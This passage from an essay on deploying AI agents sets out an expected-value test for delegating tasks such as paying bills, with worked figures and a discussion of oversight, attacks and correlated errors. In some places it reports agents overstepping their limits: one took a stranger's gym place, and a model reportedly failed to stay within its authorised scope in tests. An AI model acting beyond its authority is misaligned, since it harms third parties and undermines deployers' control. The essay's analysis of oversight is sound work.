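Another reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that autonomy is only part of what makes an agent dangerous. IMDA distinguishes between how freely an agent decides and what it can do. An agent that writes its own code on a sealed computer with no internet connection may do little harm, while one that rigidly follows a procedure could empty a bank account. This suggests that deployers should limit an agent's access before worrying about its autonomy. This reply is weaker if the agent is capable enough to get around its limits.

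Human control may also protect people less than the paper implies. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Code, most testers approved clearly dangerous commands, and IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee every agent continuously. However, the people who caught the missile error had independent information to compare, which someone clicking "approve" usually lacks. Weak approval prompts are therefore a reason to give reviewers better information or to delegate less, not to remove people altogether.

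### An expected-value test

None of these proposals tells a deployer when the benefits are large enough. For routine tasks, a deployer can estimate the average net value of handing over one task:

net value = b − h − p(1 − c)[ru + (1 − r)L]

Here b is the benefit compared with the next best way of doing the task, and h is the cost of overseeing the agent. The error rate is p, and c is the share of errors that someone catches in time. Of the errors that get through, r is the share that people can undo, at a cost of u each. The rest cause a loss of L. In this formula, a caught error adds no cost beyond h.

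Suppose that paying a bill with the agent saves $5 of time and takes $0.50 of oversight. The agent makes a mistake on 1% of bills. Undoing a mistake, for example by reclaiming a duplicate payment, costs $20, and an unrecoverable payment costs $2,000. These figures are invented and apply to both the company and the household.

The company's accounts staff catch half of the errors in time and can undo 90% of the others. An error that gets through therefore costs an average of 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $218. Such errors occur in 0.5% of bills, so the expected loss is $1.09 a bill, and the company gains $5 − $0.50 − $1.09 = $3.41 a bill. The household catches only a fifth of the errors and can undo half of the rest.

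| | Company | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in time | 50% | 20% |
| Remaining errors that can be undone | 90% | 50% |
| Average cost of an error that gets through | $218 | $1,010 |
| Expected loss per bill | $1.09 | $8.08 |
| Net value per bill | $3.41 | −$3.58 |
| Break-even error rate | 4.1% | 0.56% |

The same agent, making the same number of mistakes, is worth using at the company but not at home. To break even, the household would need an agent about seven times as reliable as the one the company would need.

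The household could also change its arrangements, and in this example limiting the damage from errors would help it more than watching the agent more closely. If it caught half of the errors instead of a fifth, it would still lose about $0.55 a bill. If it could undo 90% of the errors that got through, it would gain about $2.76 a bill. If it kept the agent's money in a separate account that limited each loss to $200, it would gain about $3.62 a bill, slightly more than the company, although the account could then pay only small bills.

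The calculation leaves out set-up costs. If the company spends $10,000 on its profile, controls and tests, it must process about 2,900 bills to recover that money, which would take nearly five months. A very thorough assessment can therefore make sense for a firm with thousands of similar tasks but be wasteful for one with fifty.

### How much evidence a deployer needs

The break-even rates also help determine how long an agent must be reliable before it is given more autonomy. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent tasks, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The company would have to check about 70 bills without finding an error to be fairly confident that the agent was below its break-even rate of 4.1%. At 20 bills a day, that would take less than a week.

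The household would need about 540 bills, which would take more than 11 years at four a month. The supplier would have changed the model long before then, and the World Economic Forum recommends that organisations consider whether such a change calls for new evidence and fresh approval. A private user therefore can't realistically establish that an agent is reliable enough for tasks with expensive mistakes. Consumer groups or regulators could do so by testing popular agents on thousands of household tasks and publishing the error rates.

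Someone also has to check every task in the trial properly, because an unnoticed error would look like a success. Even then, a trial with no errors only suggests that the agent will probably do better than break even on similar tasks under similar conditions.

### Where the calculation fails

Attackers can make a measured error rate misleading. An ordinary mistake might affect any bill, but someone who forges a bill will ask for a large payment that the company can't recover and design the bill to get past the clerk. Suppose one in ten of the agent's errors, affecting 0.1% of bills, comes from an attack that nobody catches or undoes. The total error rate is still 1%, but the company's gain falls from $3.41 to about $1.52 a bill. If criminals learn that the attack works, they will send more forged bills.

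Errors may also come all at once. If each of 10,000 bills has an independent 1% chance of error, the company should expect about 100 errors and losses of roughly $10,900. If there is instead a 1% chance that a software update makes the agent misread every bill, the expected loss is the same, but the company could lose about $1.09 million. The risk is greater still if a firm has several agents. The World Economic Forum warns that one flaw in a shared model can affect all of them.

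A firm can limit this kind of loss by having the agent work in batches. If the agent pays 50 bills and then waits for someone to check a sample, the checker should catch a mistake that affects every bill before the agent pays the other 9,950.

Rare losses are harder to deal with because a deployer may have no record of them. The household's average loss of $2,000 could come from 99 errors that cost $500 each and one that costs $150,000, such as a house deposit sent to the wrong account. After 5,000 tasks, the household would expect about 20 irreversible errors, with an 82% chance that none of them was the large one. In that case, it would estimate L at $500 and conclude that it was gaining about $2.42 a task from the agent, when the true average was a loss of $3.58.

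Even if the average is correct, it can be a poor guide for someone who can't afford the worst loss. An insurer can absorb a $150,000 loss among thousands of small gains, but a family might lose its home. The family should first rule out losses it can't afford by keeping the agent away from the family's savings, then use the calculation to decide whether the remaining tasks are worth handing over.

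Finally, a deployer can easily leave out what other people lose. When Andrew Bird's agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list, Bird's own loss was close to zero, so weighing only his own gains and losses would have favoured using the agent. The Singapore report has a similar gap, since it acknowledges that satisfying all its principles would not rule out harm to people uninvolved with the agent.

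Adding the stranger's loss to L would improve the calculation but not fully solve the problem. If Bird valued the class at $30 and the stranger valued it at $20, the total would still favour taking the place, even though the stranger was entitled to it under the gym's rules. Deployers therefore need to ask separately whether an agent might take something that belongs to someone else.

### The supplier decides first

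These tests apply only if a model is available to deploy. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release, so businesses and consumers never got to decide whether to use it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The supplier is in a good position to make this first decision because it can test a model before any customer is exposed to it. Otherwise, if a model tends to exceed its authority, thousands of deployers would each have to discover the problem, and many households would do so only after a loss.

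But a decision to release a model doesn't show that the model is suitable for a particular task. OpenAI can't know how many errors the property company's clerk catches or how much a family has in the account its agent uses. A supplier also earns money from releasing models, and customers usually can't see all the tests behind its decision. The property company should therefore run its own trial. It will also depend less on the supplier's judgement if its bank refuses payments to new payees, whatever the agent does.
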